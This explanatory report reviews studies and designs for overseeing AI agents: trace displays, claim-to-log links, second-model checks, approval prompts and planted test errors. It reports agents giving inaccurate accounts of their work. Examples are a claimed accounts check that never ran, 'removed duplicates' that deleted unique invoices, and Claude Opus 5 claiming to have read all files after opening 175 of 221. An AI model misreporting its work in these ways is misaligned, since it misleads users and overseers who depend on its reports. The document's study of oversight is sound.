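*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* describes three studies of Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that operates a web browser. Twelve employees of a large technology company took part in each study. Magentic-UI shows users a trace, which contains its plan, a description of each action, summaries and screenshots.

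In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once, as a busy user might. The result was wrong in 1 of 9 attempts to put a pizza in an online cart, 5 of 10 attempts to list tuna recipes, and 10 of 12 attempts to work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three of those six participants noticed, but none of the three reached the correct figure.

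In the one failed pizza order, the trace did not match the cart. The participant had added garlic puffs and fries to the order, and the trace showed three items in the cart. The participant read and believed this, but the cart held only two. Reading the trace more carefully would not have helped, because only the cart showed the error.

Participants also found the trace long and repetitive, so the second study tried three shorter displays. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. A written summary had citations that opened the relevant screenshots. A checklist showed what a correct answer required, followed by the agent's assumptions, for example that the family wanted no guest passes.

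| Display | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 (92%) | 390 seconds |
| Citations | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 (83%) | 390 seconds |
| Requirements and assumptions | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 (100%) | 525 seconds |

*The counts follow from the published percentages. For some tasks, the researchers also accepted "insufficient information" as a correct response.*

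People caught three more wrong answers with each display than with the one above it. Some of that difference may come from the tasks, because each display had a different set. The participants' explanations are more informative. People who accepted a wrong answer often did so because the process looked reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". Another preferred the checklist because, unlike the other two displays, it showed what the agent couldn't find.

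For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the checklist with the full trace. Users could click a requirement or assumption to see the matching text and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this display and four with the ordinary trace. Half of the answers were wrong.

| | Ordinary trace | New display | Effect size (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
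| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds | −0.29 (−1.95 to 1.26) |
| Time when catching a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence after missing an error, from 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

The published averages also imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. The two extra correct judgements with the new display came from people rejecting fewer right answers.

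### What the effect sizes mean

The effect size here is Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of the individual results and then applies a small correction for sample size. For the time people took to catch a wrong answer:

g = 0.97 × (229.6 − 270.8) / 61.7 = −0.65

The minus sign means people caught errors faster with the new display. If the times follow a bell curve, someone catching an error with the new display would be faster than someone catching one with the old display about 68% of the time. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, so the rise in confidence among people who had missed an error was large and the change in accuracy was very small.

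The uncertainty interval for time saved includes zero, so the saving could be due to chance. The interval for confidence only just excludes zero. Both intervals are probably too narrow, because the calculation treats each answer as coming from a different person, when 12 people gave all of them.

The study was also too small to rule out a useful gain in accuracy. It had 24 wrong answers per display, but by a standard calculation it needed about 90 to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 54% to 74%.

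Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the checklist's green ticks may have contributed to the misplaced confidence. They filled in the checklist by hand and ticked every requirement marked as met in the trace, even where the trace was false. A checklist based on an agent's own account would repeat its false claims in a more convincing form, so software should fill in the ticks from the action log or the files.

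### Plan, log and report side by side

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich recommend that products show the agent's report alongside its plan and action log. The display would match planned steps to actions and flag any steps the agent didn't carry out and any actions it hadn't planned. For the invoices, it would flag "run the accounts check" because no action matches that step.

The case for this display rests on their finding that reports drift towards the plan when the work departs from it. Nobody has tested the display with people. It would give them more to read, and a person looking at one panel can miss what is in another, as happened to people supervising Operator.

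Marking the actions that weren't in the agent's plan would help little, because most of the log would be marked. In the coding sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied, an average of 87% of logged actions matched no step in the plan, mainly because plans are short and logs are long. A list of planned steps with no matching action would be much shorter, since a typical plan had six steps and agents abandoned about 28% of them.

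Plans may be more useful before the work starts. Chen and colleagues compared supervision strategies in a study with 48 people, and agents took fewer problematic actions under the strategies built around a plan.

### Links from claims to the log

A display can connect each sentence of a report to the log entries behind it. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes a program that runs alongside a coding agent and copies its session records unchanged. An AI model then groups the records into steps and draws labelled links between them, such as "produces", "checked by" and "supports". A reader can start from a claim, follow the links back to a test or a changed file, and open the original record.

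In one example, an agent added a function to NetworkX, a Python library, and its tests passed. It then checked how similar functions handled missing data, changed its code and ran a second test. The agent mentioned one passing run in its final message, while the links showed which test had covered which part of the function.

The evidence for LEDGER is two such examples, with no user test. Kim and colleagues also warn that the links can be incomplete or wrong, because a model creates them. The underlying records are more reliable because a program copies them by fixed rules. A wrong link could do more harm than no link if a reader trusts a claim because it has a link, without opening it.

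*HANSEL* tested a related design with 14 people. The design reopens the web pages behind an agent's answer, restores the agent's searches and filters, and highlights the relevant text. People who judged an answer correctly took an average of 130 seconds with this design and 168 seconds with ordinary source links. Participants corrected 19 of 28 wrong answers with the design and 17 with the links, a difference that could easily be chance. Their confidence was 6.1 out of 7 with the design and 4.8 with the links.

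In two experiments, people worked faster and felt more confident but did not clearly catch more errors. Some people using *HANSEL* checked only that the agent had taken the expected steps, not whether it had done so correctly. In an earlier test, the model that chooses which pages to show missed about 14% of the relevant ones, so the page that would expose an error might not appear.

Links may work better for claims about actions than for answers to questions. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises five studies with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced people's overreliance on AI only when checking took less effort than doing the task themselves. A user can check whether a script ran with one click if the link leads to the right entry, but checking that an apartment is the cheapest in Detroit can mean repeating most of the search. Users can also learn something from an empty link. In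 one of the sessions behind *HANSEL*, the agent answered from memory, so the display would have had no page to show.

### Marks on unverified outcomes

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest that displays treat claims about outcomes differently from claims about actions. An action claim such as "I emailed the supplier" can link to the call that sent the email. An outcome claim such as "The accounts check passes" needs a link to an action that could have established the result, and the display would mark the claim if the log contained no such action.

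This mark would show people what to examine, which was the step where the programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment failed most often. About a third of the claims in real coding reports are outcome claims, and a typical report contains four claims, so a reader would usually see at most one or two marks per report.

The difficulty is deciding which actions count as verification. A model as lenient as the one Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used would leave some false claims unmarked, and readers might assume that unmarked claims are true.

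A safer rule is to label every outcome claim "not verified" unless a program finds a specific log entry that supports it, such as a run of the named script that finished without an error. If the program misses a matching entry, the reader gets an unnecessary warning rather than false reassurance. Some claims, such as that a bug is fixed, would always carry the label because no single action can establish them. Nobody has measured how people respond to these labels.

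### Checks by a second model

Another AI model can read the log and check the work before the user sees the report. *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) describes a dashboard for people who run several agents at once, with an automated "manager" that does this check. The manager splits the task into criteria, looks for evidence in the session record and the files, and judges each criterion. If something is missing, the manager sends its findings to the agent and has it continue working.

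The researchers tested the manager 50 times with each of four small models on a task that required 15 files summarising an invented patient's records. One check raised the completion rate from 10% to 26% for the smallest model, 54% to 70% and 44% to 78% for the next two, and 92% to 98% for the largest.

These gains show that a second model can find missing work, but the test was easier than ordinary use. A fixed program had already identified the unfinished runs, and the manager checked only those, so the test could not measure how often the manager would reject finished work. The program checked only whether the files existed, not what they contained. The test also did not compare using the manager with simply telling the agent to continue.

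False alarms matter because most reports may be accurate. Suppose ten of 100 reports contain a false claim, and the second model flags eight of them along with nine of the 90 accurate ones. The user gets 17 warnings, nine of them mistaken, and two false reports get no warning. The user may then trust those two more than they would have without the check. Showing the relevant log entry with each warning would at least let the user resolve most of the warnings quickly.

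The AI approvers that Kodathala and colleagues tested caught far more attacks when they read a description of the real action instead of the agent's own description. A second model that sees only the agent's report has no more information about the action than the user does.

### Finding facts in AgentGUI

Zhao and colleagues also tested their dashboard with eight people, who answered questions about an agent's work, such as how it had spent its time and which files it had produced. They averaged 90 seconds per question, compared with 145 seconds on an older dashboard, and answered 93% correctly, compared with 80%. One score of 50% on the older dashboard accounts for part of the gap in accuracy.

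The participants knew what to look for and the quiz told them where to find it, so none of the questions tested whether they would notice a false report on their own. A user who wondered whether the accounts check had run could probably find out faster with AgentGUI, but the dashboard might not prompt a user to check.

### Prompts only for risky actions

Constant prompts wear people out, so many designers reserve prompts for actions that could do serious harm. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends logging low-risk steps for later review and asking the user before steps such as payments and deletions. It also recommends reversible actions where possible, such as saving a draft or moving a file to a recycle bin.

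The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) watched agents more closely when the risk was higher, and several skipped the agent's reasoning because it took too long to read. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models a reviewer's attention as a limited supply that each prompt uses up. In the paper's simulation, prompting the reviewer more often helps only up to a point, after which fatigue outweighs the extra chances to catch something. This result still needs to be tested with people.

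Prompting only for commands that are hard to undo would interrupt a typical coding user about once every five sessions, but could miss dangerous actions that look routine.

Prompts also can't expose missing work. The harness can prompt the user before the agent sends an email, but if the agent never runs an accounts check, no prompt appears. Users also need a way to step in at other times. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt agents more often.

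### Pauses that ask for a judgement first

Some displays make people think before they can accept an AI system's suggestion, for example by asking for their own answer first. Researchers call these cognitive forcing functions. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) found that these displays reduced overreliance more than explanations did. However, people liked the displays less, and the benefit was mainly for people who enjoy demanding thinking.

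Later results are mixed. According to *AI Watchdog*, three such designs failed to reduce the influence of AI recommendations on 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested the idea on AI plans for writing tasks. They gave 214 people a plan and a draft for each of five tasks, and planted errors in three of the tasks. Before the final review, one group had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, another had to say what would happen if a step changed, a third did both, and a fourth answered no questions.

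The group that looked for assumptions accepted the fewest faulty drafts, but the difference was statistically significant only when compared with the "what if" group, not with the group that had no questions. In a second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the assumptions group however gave less accurate feedback than the group without questions. Participants found the "what if" questions more helpful. These results are weak support for adding a compulsory question to every report.

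A pause also works only if the person has some basis for judging. A harness could ask the invoice user how many files they expected to lose before showing the number 14, but a user who never counted the duplicates would be guessing. Asking how much they expected to pay would work better for a payment, because the user chose the amount.

Involving people at every step is a stronger version of the same idea. PISTA, a spreadsheet agent described in *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026), splits its work into steps that the user can inspect and change. In a test with 16 people, participants found errors that a review at the end would have missed. But they had to stay involved throughout, and many people use an agent so that they can do something else.

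### Planted test errors

Airports test baggage screeners by occasionally adding a picture of a weapon to the X-ray image of an ordinary bag. The software then tells the screener whether they caught it. Real threats are rare, so the tests help keep screeners from ceasing to expect them. The results also show the airport how well each screener is doing.

A harness could do the same with agents' reports. It might add a false sentence, such as "I also ran the backup", to one report in 20 and reveal the test as soon as the user accepts the report. If one report in 100 contained a real error, the user would see five planted errors for every real one and have more reason to keep checking.

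No published experiment appears to have tried this with agents' reports. Anthropic showed with planted commands that such a test can measure attention. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, feedback on earlier mistakes may have helped the programmers catch later ones.

The drawback is that the harness would deliberately show its user false statements. Someone might act on a planted sentence before the harness revealed it, but this is manageable if the harness delays the effects of that action until the user has seen the correction. A harder problem is that users might dismiss a real error as another test, because people who expect tests may stop treating errors as urgent.

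It also takes many planted errors to estimate one person's catch rate. If a user catches four out of ten, their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 74%. A company with hundreds of reviewers could learn a lot from such tests, but for a person working alone, they would mostly serve as reminders to pay attention.

### The invoice screen, redrawn

Mittal and colleagues recommend organising a display around what the user asked for. The invoice user made three requests, so the final screen can have three rows. The harness fills in the second column from its own records and keeps the agent's words in a separate column.

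| You asked the agent to | What the records show | What the agent wrote | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete duplicate invoices | The agent deleted 14 files. **Two have no remaining copy: invoice-17.pdf and invoice-22.pdf.** The other 12 have identical copies in the folder. | "I removed the duplicates" | Restore the two files |
| Run the accounts check | **The log has no entry for a run.** The agent opened the script (call 5). | "the accounts check passes" (not verified) | Run the check |
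| Email the supplier a summary | The mail service accepted the email (call 8). There is no confirmation of delivery. | "I emailed the supplier" | Open the email |

When the email bounces, the harness matches the notice to call 8, changes the third row to "**Delivery failed: no such address**", and adds a button to correct the address. The user may have closed the screen by then, so the harness should also send a notification.

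The first row comes from a diff and a search for identical files, and the second from a mark on an outcome claim. Each call number links to its log entry. The screen has no green ticks, because a tick beside "14 files" could make readers think all 14 deletions were correct. Restoring the two files requires a copy of the folder made before the agent started.

The screen now shows all three problems even to users who aren't curious enough to open the log. It also does the comparison for users, much as a list of candidates helped voters check their ballots. But nobody has tested this screen, and some users would probably ignore the bold text, as many bank customers ignored a full-page warning.

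The screen depends on a complete log and on the list of requests. If a model wrote the list and left out the accounts check, the second row would be missing. The user should therefore see the list and be able to correct it before the agent begins.

The same layout could work for longer jobs. For the release check in which Claude Opus 5 claimed to have read everything, the harness could display "opened 175 of 221 files" and list the other 46. A program can easily count opened files, which would be tedious for a person. But a manager deciding on the release would still need another way to judge whether the agent had understood the 175 files it opened.
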